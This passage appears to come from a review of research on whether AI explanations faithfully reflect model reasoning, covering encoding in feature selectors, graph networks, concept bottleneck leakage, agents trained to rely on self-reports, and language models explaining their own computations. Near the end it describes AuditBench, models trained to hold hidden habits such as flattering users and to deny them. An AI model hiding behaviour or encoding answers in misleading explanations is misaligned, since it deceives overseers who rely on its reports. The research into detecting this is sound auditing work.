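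*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) showed the weakness on film reviews. The researchers constructed explanations using a model's predicted labels but no other information about how the model worked. They counted a method as detected if its scores with EVAL-X were more than 10% below its ordinary scores. EVAL-X failed to detect one method, which relied on how strongly words are associated with each label, at any explanation length from 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

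Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers both kinds of failure. A selection encodes if knowing which features were chosen helps to predict the answer even after their values are known. In the film review, the choice of "great" over the equally available criticism is itself a clue. A selection that does not encode contains all the informative features that went into choosing it, so readers can trust what it shows. Puli and colleagues proved that the scores ROAR, EVAL-X and FRESH do not reliably rank such selections above encoding ones. They developed STRIPE-X, a score that does, and used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of the sentiment of film reviews.

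### The same failure in graph networks

The design is still used for graph data, such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are edges. In a self-explaining graph network, an extractor picks part of the graph and a classifier predicts from that part. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) proved that five such architectures can reach the best possible accuracy while their explanations contain only nodes that appear in every graph.

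In Azzolin and colleagues' example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node if not, which encodes the answer in the same way as the four-pixel code. They point to similar failures in models that select text and in concept bottleneck models, which predict from scores for named concepts.

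Tests that remove the explanation and check whether the answer changes are of little use against this, because the classifier does depend on the green or violet node. Azzolin and colleagues' test, EST, keeps the explanation, removes various other parts of the graph, and runs the extractor and classifier again. If any of the altered graphs gets a different answer, EST rejects the explanation as insufficient. For instance, when EST keeps the violet node and removes enough blue nodes, the extractor switches to green and the answer changes.

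The tests were compared on networks deliberately trained to give explanations that highlight irrelevant nodes. On the coloured graphs, several established tests rejected almost none of these explanations, while EST rejected about half with 50 alterations per graph and about 65% with more. EST can also reject good explanations, because the network may give a different answer for an altered graph just because the graph is unusual.

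The proof shows only that such solutions exist, so the researchers also trained networks in the ordinary way, with settings that encouraged small explanations. The results for two of the architectures, SMGNN and GSAT, varied widely:

| Data | Architecture | Accuracy | Explanations rejected by EST | What the explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | green and violet nodes |
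| Digits as graphs | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | background |
| Digits as graphs | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | the digit |
| Sentiment of sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | emotional words |
| Sentiment of sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | the whole sentence |

The same architecture highlighted sensible words in one task and empty background in another, and this difference did not show in its accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues conclude that practitioners cannot control which kind of solution they get from training. The last row shows that an explanation that includes everything always passes EST, a limit EST shares with the inserted-word test for language models.

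### Joint training with a term for agreement

Joint training can also make explanations more faithful. Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, explained predictions with training examples instead of input features. Their predictor is an ordinary network that sees the whole input. The explainer takes the activations from the predictor's last hidden layer, measures how similar they are to those of a few stored training examples, and adds up the similarities with a weight for each example and class. This gives a prediction of its own, with a short list of examples as the reason. The training loss has three parts:

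loss = prediction error + λ × disagreement between predictor and explainer + η × number of examples used

Iwata and Yoshikawa count an explanation as faithful if the predictor and the explainer choose the same class. They compared joint training with fitting the explainer to an already trained predictor with fixed weights, which is close to the observer design. They tested both on four datasets, from 214 glass samples to 2,310 image segments, with ten random splits of each. The already trained predictors were accurate, but explainers that used few examples often disagreed with them. Joint training reached similar accuracy with higher agreement, although the paper presents these results only as graphs. Using the explainer itself as the predictor guaranteed perfect agreement but lowered accuracy.

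In joint training, raising λ generally increased agreement but reduced accuracy. On the image segments, joint training took 19,184 seconds, compared with 11,330 for fitting an explainer afterwards, though the second figure excludes the time needed to train the predictor.

Two differences from L2X help explain the better outcome. First, the loss directly penalises disagreement between the predictor and the explainer, so training can change the predictor's activations until a few examples are enough to reproduce its answers. Second, the stored examples and their weights are the same for every input, so the choice of examples cannot encode the answer for any particular input.

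The similarities could still encode the predictor's answer. On a set of photographs in ten classes, the method tended to store one representative image per class. If the shared layers place all trucks close together, "similar to this truck" may only mean that the network classified the image as a truck. The explanation would score as faithful on Iwata and Yoshikawa's measure because the predictor's and explainer's outputs would match, but a user would not know what in the photograph led to the answer.

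## Concept bottlenecks and agents that read their own reports

A concept bottleneck model also divides the work between two networks, but the first passes the second a list of named scores. For example, the concept network takes a photograph of a bird and scores attributes such as "black wings". The label network then predicts the species from those scores alone. Every photograph gets scores for the same attributes, so the concept network can't signal the species by choosing what to show, as a selector can, but it can still signal the species through the scores themselves.

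Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the design on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The second was identifying 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The training data for both tasks had to include the correct concepts as well as the correct answers.

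### Three ways to train the same model

In independent training, the concept network learns from the correct concepts, and the label network learns to predict the label from those correct concepts. The two networks meet only when the model is in use. In sequential training, the concept network comes first, and the label network then learns from its predicted scores. Joint training adjusts both networks at once:

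choose both networks to minimise: label loss + λ × concept loss

This is the built-in objective from the start, except that the model must also compute its answer from the explanation. A small λ lets the model change its concept predictions to predict the label better, while a very large λ makes joint training equivalent to sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct value.

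| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network with a probe | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays under any training scheme. It did reduce accuracy on the birds, where joint training recovered more than half of the loss. By these figures alone, joint training looks like the best choice.

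The last row is a small test of the observer design. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network without concepts, then fitted a linear probe, a very simple observer, to read the concepts from its activations. The probe made more errors than the bottleneck models. But these were errors about the bird or the knee, so they don't measure how faithfully the probe reported what the network used.

A network trained to predict species and attributes side by side from shared activations had the lowest species error, 16.2%, but editing its attribute scores has no effect on the species it predicts. In a bottleneck model, a user can correct a score and get a new prediction. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, because its label network had learned from correct values.

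One joint model, trained with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, did slightly worse on the X-rays after the corrections. If its bone spur score had measured only bone spurs, replacing that score with the true value should have helped.

### What a score of 0.61 can carry

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings, and the concept network's highest possible score for black wings is 0.64 for either species. Joint training can lower the score for one species to 0.61 and leave the other at 0.64. A person would read both scores as "probably black wings", but the label network can learn that a score below 0.625 means the species with the lowered score.

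The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the right answer. Lowering one score therefore raises the average concept loss by 0.024. Telling the two species apart instead of guessing lowers the label loss by up to 0.69, so training favours the code unless λ is above about 29. If a user corrects both scores to 1, the model can no longer tell the species apart.

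Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage of this kind by training X-ray models with one concept at a time and comparing them with a network that received the true value of that concept. Averaged over the ten concepts, the grade error was 0.69 with the true value, 0.68 with independent training, 0.64 with sequential training and 0.47 with joint training. The joint model's error was 0.42 with all ten concepts, so using only one raised it by just 0.05 on average. The single concept score must have carried much more information than the concept it was named after.

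They also mapped which parts of a bird photograph influenced the wing-pattern score, and found that the whole bird did, under both joint and independent training. They caution that such maps may not suit these models. Another possible explanation is that Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same attributes, so a network that recognises the species by its shape can infer the wing pattern without using the wings. The explanation would then list attributes the model had inferred from the species, although it was supposed to use the attributes to identify the species.

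Separate training reduces leakage but does not always remove it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept network to score whether a handwritten digit was a four or a five, using images that contained neither. They then froze it and trained a label network to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. The correct answer for both concepts was "no" for every image, so the label network's accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. Each score reflects how closely an image resembles a four or a five, which helps to identify the digit, even though the concept network was not trained to encode anything about odd and even numbers.

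Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another of their experiments, the label was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two have the same sign, they determine the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third number, so the true concepts allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models with small λ exceeded 90%, so their scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

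### Hard concepts and unnamed channels

The obvious remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only yes or no instead of decimals and whose label network learns from the correct concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022) compared hard models with soft ones, which pass on probabilities. They also built a hard model that predicts the concepts one after another, using its earlier answers so it can avoid impossible combinations such as fur and scales. The table gives their results on the birds, with approximate training times calculated from their figures.

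| Model | All 112 attributes right | Species right | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 53 min |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 53 min |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 53 min |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 128 min |
| Hard, one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% | 277 min |

The first column counts only photographs with every attribute right, so even a low error rate per attribute can bring it close to zero. In the third row, the model names the species correctly four times out of five but almost never gets every attribute right. The best hard model comes within a point of the best soft one on species accuracy but takes about five times as long to train. This comparison is imperfect because the hard models trained for more rounds and had a larger label network.

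Hard concepts don't rule out leakage entirely. Mahinpei and colleagues used random dividing lines through the data to define meaningless yes-or-no concepts, and found that a modest number of them still helped predict whether a digit was even. Together, enough yes-or-no answers can describe an image in ways that the concepts' individual names don't suggest.

The larger drawback appears when the list of concepts is incomplete, because a hard model cannot use anything the list leaves out. Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself. When they trained with only some of the attributes, the channel brought the hard model up to the accuracy of the soft one. Users who need a full explanation can switch the channel off, but the predictions are then less accurate. On a second task, scoring hospital patients' vital signs, training with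 both additions took about 19 times as long as training a soft model.

Koh and colleagues warned that an unnamed channel might also carry information about the named concepts, so that correcting a concept would have less effect than it should. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked well. But in Mahinpei and colleagues' jointly trained soft model, an extra unnamed score did not reliably capture the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones.

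### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score based on mutual information:

leakage = (information the predicted concept gives about the label − information the true concept gives) ÷ total uncertainty about the label

If the true wing colour removes 20% of the uncertainty about the species and the predicted wing-colour score removes 35%, the leakage is 0.15. Negative results count as zero. A second measure captures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about one another than the true concepts do.

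Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. In one comparison, two models of simple rendered shapes predicted every concept and label correctly. They differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model lost no accuracy, but the second scored 67 percentage points below a label network trained on the true concepts.

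Across eight datasets, the correlation between the first leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values often harmed training. Leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were missing, and in seven of nine when the label network was too simple for the task.

Other measures compare how well classifiers predict the label from predicted concepts with how well they predict it from true ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) includes one that starts with the concepts least related to the label, where any advantage for the predicted concepts gives the most reason to suspect leakage. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues developed another in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) and found that its stability depended on the type of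 classifier they used.

A low leakage score does not show that an explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied Parisini and colleagues' scores to four designs. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts do not need to carry extra information.

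### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the score for tumour grade also comes to contain information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. They conclude that this kind of model does not suit a task when the concepts are insufficient and nobody can supply more.

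Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, objects that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so this rule would exclude most practical uses. The paper proposes to allow leakage but keep it away from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, it adds a term to the joint loss:

extra term = λ × label loss when every named concept has its true value

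The main test used the birds with only 22 attributes, plus 500 unnamed numbers. This model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model without the unnamed numbers, and it responded well to corrections. For each species, the paper compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two label networks. On average, the networks shared 4.31 of the five, almost as many as two independent models with different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra term, they shared only 2.01.

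The extra term therefore makes the label network use the named attributes much as a leak-free model does. But the gain of nearly 26 points must come from information that the attributes don't express. When the unnamed numbers determine which of two similar species the model picks, the displayed attributes may all be correct without being the reason for the choice.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, so a partial explanation with high accuracy is better. That holds for explaining why the correct answer is correct, but it is less convincing for explaining the model, because a hard bottleneck's prediction follows from its displayed concepts even when the prediction is wrong.

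### Language models with a concept layer

The same design is now used in general language models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens and, according to the company, can trace each token it generates to the preceding text, to concepts that people can understand and to its training data. Users can suppress or amplify a concept without retraining the model. The company says it performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data, so it appears to be competitive despite the concept layer.

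A forum post on GreaterWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the design as a sparse autoencoder placed just before the layer that chooses the next token. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The post tentatively suggests that a training loss ties these features to labelled concepts. It objects that such a loss could make the model look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

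If the output layer receives only these features, they must affect the output. But evidence from smaller bottlenecks suggests that a feature labelled with one concept may also carry other information that helps predict the next token. If amplifying a feature produces text about its labelled concept, the label is at least partly right, but this doesn't show what else the feature contributes without steering. A list of concepts can also hardly cover everything a language model needs to predict any possible text.

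### Training an agent to rely on its own reports

A concept bottleneck forces a model to compute its answer only from its explanation. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried to give explanations a similar influence without this restriction. Their agents were networks that act step by step in an environment and carry a memory from one step to the next. An ordinary decoder, which is a simple observer, can translate this memory into a readable report. But Roy et al. point out that such a decoder shows only that the memory contains some information, not that the agent acts on it.

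Their task takes place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with one of four invented names, such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent starts in the central room with an instruction to collect, say, the gavagai. It can read a duck's name only by going up to the duck. It earns a reward for touching the right one, then returns to the centre for a new instruction. The ducks usually keep their names, but with 10% probability they swap at random, so a good agent has to remember which duck is where and notice when that changes.

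At every step, the agent produces a report of where each duck is. The training data for the reports are the ducks' true locations. Feeding the report back to the agent as an input at the next step gives it a possible influence on behaviour, but the agent has little reason to use it, since its memory already holds the same information. Causal Self-Talk creates a reason by sometimes taking the memory away:

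ordinary step: new memory = f(new observation, report, current memory)

training intervention: new memory = f(new observation, report, memory from the start of the episode)

At the start of an episode the agent has not yet seen any ducks. After an intervention, the report is therefore its only source for what it has learned since then. The researchers tried three ways of training the agent to use it:

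- With reinforcement learning, the agent loses its memory at random moments, with a 3% chance at each step, and has to go on earning rewards with the help of the report.
- With policy distillation, the agent never loses its memory while acting. Training replays recorded episodes and adjusts the network so that, with the old memory and the report, it would choose the same actions as it did with its full memory.
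- With memory reconstruction, training also uses recordings, but the network has to rebuild the full memory from the old one and the report.

### Altering a report and watching where the agent goes

To test correlational faithfulness, the researchers checked whether the agent next went to the room where its report placed the requested duck. To test causal faithfulness, they inserted a report that put the duck in a random room and checked whether the agent went there. The causal test is stricter than checking for any change in behaviour, and the driving model ORION would have failed it.

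On the first test, agents with ordinary decoders did about as well as those trained with Causal Self-Talk. But an ordinary decoder's report never reaches the agent, so, as with the driving models, agreement did not show that the report influenced the agent. Feeding the report back without the memory interventions raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially when the report was a simple table of ducks and rooms.

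Results were weaker when the report was a sentence about the location of a single duck. Reinforcement learning still worked best and policy distillation had a moderate effect, while memory reconstruction either disrupted the agent's learning or left the reports with no influence. Roy and colleagues present these results as graphs, based on at least five training runs per method. All the agents earned similarly high rewards, so the training did not visibly reduce performance on this easy task.

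In a final experiment, the ducks swapped names before every instruction, and the researchers inserted reports with the correct new locations. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk used these reports to find the right duck, again most effectively after reinforcement learning. A person could therefore steer the agent by editing its reports.

The researchers had to reset the agent's memory each time they inserted a report, so the tests show only that the agent follows a report when it has nothing else to rely on. During normal play the agent also has its memory, and it could be acting on that while the report merely matches it. The researchers suggest resetting to later points in the episode, so that the agent learns to combine a report with what it still remembers, but they did not test this.

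### What gives the words their meaning

In both methods, making the explanation influence the decision is easier than keeping its words to their ordinary meaning. Joint training of a bottleneck makes the decision depend on the concept scores, but the score for black wings can still be a code for the species. Training with values from outside the model keeps the words to their ordinary meaning. The label network in an independent or hard bottleneck learns from concepts that people supplied, so a private code would be of no use to it.

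Causal Self-Talk has a weaker safeguard, since the agent learns from its own reports. The loss on the ducks' true locations trains the reports to be accurate, and the agent receives definite words or choices instead of decimals, which leaves less room for a code. When the researchers inserted reports they had written themselves, the agent still went to the room named in the report, which is good evidence that the safeguard was enough here. However, Roy and colleagues note that accurate reports were also the most useful for earning rewards in their task, which may not be true elsewhere.

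Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments show how much the outside values can do on their own. One of the networks had no concept loss and no bottleneck, but 22 of its internal numbers were overwritten with the true bird attributes while it learned to name the species. After training, it responded to corrections. The numbers it computed itself also distinguished birds with an attribute from birds without it, with an average score of 81%, where 50% is chance.

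All of these methods require someone to know the right values during training. That is feasible for wing colours and the positions of ducks, which anyone can check in the photograph or the simulation. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a complete answer to "Why did you do that?" might also have to cover the agent's goals and plans, and there is no such record of those to train on.

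## A model explaining itself compared with another model explaining it

Researchers can, however, measure some facts about a language model's internal workings and train a model to state them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* and asked which model learns the task best. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

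The researchers copied the target, fine-tuned the copy to give explanations, and left the target frozen. The explainer is an observer model that starts out with the target's weights, so its explanations are not strictly built in. Li and colleagues call this self-explanation only loosely, but they consider explaining existing models more useful than keeping the explainer and target identical. Training the target itself may also change its behaviour until the original explanations no longer fit, a problem that the paper's first author, Li (2026), describes in *Introspective Interpretability*.

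### How measurements become training labels

Li and colleagues trained explainers to answer three kinds of question, one of which is what a feature encodes. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, a fixed list of numbers that the activations for a word can match more or less closely. If the match is close for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The features came from sparse autoencoders, and the descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public website where a language model had labelled each feature based on text that activates it. To ask about a feature, the researchers put its numbers into the explainer's prompt where a word's numbers would normally go.

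Another kind of question is whether swapping activations changes the target's answer. The target receives "Paris is the capital of", but the researchers replace its activations for one word, across a block of eight or nine layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The target may still answer "France" or switch to "Italy", and its answer becomes the label. The explainer receives the sentence, the location of the swap and the inserted activations.

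In the last kind of task, the explainer has to say how removing part of the input would affect the target's answer. The researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions, then ran the target with and without the hint. The explainer reads the question and the hint, and has to state whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. It receives no activations for this task.

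All three use the same objective, where φ stands for the explainer's weights:

choose φ to minimise the average of: −log p(measured answer | question about the target)

This is the observer objective with labels that don't depend on what people find convincing. The researchers balanced the swaps and hints so that about half changed the target's output. Otherwise an explainer could have scored well by always answering "unchanged".

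### The copy against other models

For the first kind of question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The explainers trained only on features, but the researchers also tested them on full activations from web text and on differences between the activations for two similar sentences. Another language model used each description to predict how active the feature or activation would be on each word of a text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. For new features, a judge model also rated how well each description matched the Neuronpedia label.

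| Explainer | New features, match with label | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the target | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, unaligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
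| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Untrained copy, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The 70B model is much larger than the target and its activations contain more numbers, so it needs a projection, a set of weights that converts the target's activations into its own format. In the unaligned version, the projection started from random values. In the aligned version, the researchers first trained it to turn the target's activations into the ones the 70B model computes for the same text. Even with this alignment, the 70B model did worse than the copy.

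The copy beat Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, by six points on new features and by almost 29 points on full activations, which neither model had trained on. The copy's score without any explanation training (bottom row) helps explain the larger gap. It was already 43.3 on full activations when the researchers inserted them at five different strengths and kept the best description. Most of the copy's ability on this test therefore came from already being able to use the target's activations, and training added only about six points.

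For the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues used both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B as targets. The table shows how often each explainer's whole answer was right, including the target's new output.

| Target and question | Copy of the target | The other model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, swapped activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama, swapped activation | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
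| Qwen, removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama, removed hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

The copy did better in every comparison, by 25 points in the third row and by 7 to 10 points in the others. Training mattered far more than the choice of explainer. Untrained Qwen predicted that only 8.6% of the hints would change the answer, when about half of them did.

### Learning from fewer labels

The copy also needed less training data to approach its final score. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set, it scored about 44 points on full activations, which was 89% of its final score. Qwen scored about 10 points, 46% of its much lower final score. On the judge's ratings of new features, the copy reached 71% of its final score and Qwen 35%.

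In her essay, Li attributes this to the representations a copy shares with its target. The copy can reuse its mechanisms for turning activations into language, while a different model must first learn how the target's activations correspond to its own. This matters because each label takes computation or human work to produce. But on full activations, 44 points is hardly more than the 43.3 that the untrained copy scored with five attempts. The small training set helped more on new features, raising the judge's rating from 40 to about 54.

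### Similar activations or self-knowledge

Llama-3-8B has different weights from the target, yet it explained the target about as well as the copy did. Li and colleagues compared the models' activations on the same text and found that Llama-3-8B's were 97% similar to the target's. The similarity was 85% for the chat version, 21% for the aligned 70B model and 0.1% for Qwen. The scores on full activations follow the same order.

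The two versions of the 70B model provide the best evidence that similarity matters, because they differ only in how the projection was initialized. Aligning it raised the score on full activations from 12.6 to 33.8 without making the explainer any closer to being the target model. With Gemma-2-9B as the target, its chat version scored 57.1, higher than the copy at 43.5 and Llama-3.1-8B at 34.5. Li and colleagues suggest that the chat version's extra skills outweighed the slight mismatch in activations.

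These results contradict the hypothesis as worded, because another model can match or beat a copy of the target. They fit a weaker version, in which access is a matter of degree and closely related models have much of it. Li describes such a scale in her essay, from explainers with a completely different architecture to a model that reasons directly about itself.

The swapped activations raise another doubt. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation, the copy of Qwen still got 59.9% of answers right, compared with 64.0% when it received the activation. Llama got 54.1% right with the activation. More than half of the copy's lead over Llama therefore did not come from reading the activation. The copy probably did better because it has almost the same knowledge as the target and so gives similar answers to the same prompts.

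The same explanation could account for the removed hints. A copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer without a hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn where Qwen's answers differ from its own. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that earlier evidence of self-prediction is also consistent with this kind of simulation. Li's essay tries to rule out simulation as an explanation by requiring that the rival explainer have the same resources, including the means to run the target. The hint experiment does not meet that standard because Llama could not run Qwen.

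How the copy makes its predictions may not matter to a user who only wants them to be correct, but it matters for the claim that the copy inspects its own workings. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because every task a language model performs uses its internal states. For example, a model uses its own activations to classify the sentiment of a review, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence of a separate process that represents those states as states of the model.

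### Errors in the labels

An explainer can be only as informative as the measurements it is trained on. The hint labels come directly from running the target twice, but the feature labels are a language model's guesses about what the activating texts have in common. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had given the lowest rating. They attributed 43.5% of these failures to poor Neuronpedia labels and 11% to the judge. In another 18%, the feature was active too rarely to describe well. The remaining 27% or so were the explainer's own errors.

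One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". Its official label referred to computational and algorithmic processes, while the copy correctly described it as comparisons and contrasts. On a test of how well descriptions predict a feature's activity, the official labels scored 43.3 and the copy's descriptions scored 45.1. Training on thousands of labels can average out random mistakes, but not a mistake that most labels share. The scoring model was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so the test might miss such a mistake.

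Even a perfect feature description covers only which inputs activate the feature, not whether the feature influenced a particular answer. Of the three tasks, only the swaps and the hints measure an effect on the output. Anyone with access to the target model can repeat those experiments instead of asking an explainer.

### No advantage on broader questions

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested for privileged access in nearly the same pair of models and found none. An automated investigator generated the questions by searching a model's responses to real prompts for unexpected behaviour, editing the prompts and measuring what changed. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30.

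The explainers had to predict whether an edit would change a given behaviour. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on 23,944 examples about themselves and, in a separate run, on 23,944 examples about the other model. For both targets, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model trained to explain itself.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. The effect may be fragile, since an earlier study with hints and a different pair of models also found no advantage. Or the explainer may have to learn how the target generally behaves before inside information can help, which takes more examples when the behaviours are so varied. The answer format may also matter, because Karvonen's explainers answered only yes or no, while Li's also had to give the target's new answer, which is where a copy's similar knowledge should help most.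 With Llama as the target and scoring only whether its answer would change, Li's copy led Qwen by just 74.2 to 71.3. But the gap was still wide with Qwen as the target, at 87.0 to 70.5, so the format cannot be the whole reason.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, advises caution about the hypothesis. It cites a study in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting that of other models. It also cites evidence that observers can pass standard tests without reading any activations, so a high score is weak evidence of any kind of access.

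### Explanations from models that gave the same answer

Li and Karvonen both trained their explainers for the task. Mayne and colleagues used their normalised gain to compare explanations that models give when asked, without further training. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and measured the gain again. The predictors also came from other families, so that neither kind of explanation would benefit from a predictor that resembled its source.

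| Family of the target | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with an outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The target's own explanations helped the predictors more in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. The differences were statistically reliable but small. Outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the help came from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

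The outside models were also at a disadvantage because each was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the target's, and none had trained on the target's behaviour. The result therefore shows that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, but it doesn't rule out that an outside explainer could learn it. Some of the advantage of self-explanation may come from the hidden reasoning that many of these models write before answering. The Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest. In a summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues mention that models may pick up facts about their own behaviour during training, which would be a simpler explanation than introspection.

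The gain from the explanations also depended heavily on the subject. Averaged over the models, it was 42.8% for diabetes predictions but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations did not help at all. Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the explanations.

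When the task was to predict a person's income, explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor if the changed detail was education or occupation. Changing race, sex or age made no difference to that risk, so the failures did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the details most relevant to the task.

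### Adapters that report learned habits

A third design, between the built-in and observer designs, uses an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that engineers can attach to a finished model and later remove. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter that makes many versions of a model describe their own habits.

They started with Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned it in many separate ways, giving each version a known habit. One version, for example, adds new mistakes when a user asks it to correct spelling. They built nearly 700 such versions in eight categories and used six of the categories for their main adapter. With θᵢ for the weights of version i and A for the adapter, the objective is:

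choose A to minimise the average over all versions of: explanation loss(θᵢ + A), with every θᵢ held fixed

When the version with the spelling habit is asked whether it does anything unusual, the loss is low if it describes that habit. The same adapter has to work for every version, so it cannot memorise one description and must produce different reports depending on the weights it is attached to. A second stage of training used pairs of reports to train the adapter to prefer the more accurate one, in order to reduce invented habits.

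The target's own weights produce the explanation, as in the built-in design. But the target itself doesn't change, as in the observer design, because engineers can remove the adapter before ordinary use. The reports differ from most explanations in this field because they describe what a model tends to do rather than why it made a particular decision.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and to deny having them. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. When the agent could use the adapter, at least one guess was right in 59% of cases, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internals. The adapter described the habit correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

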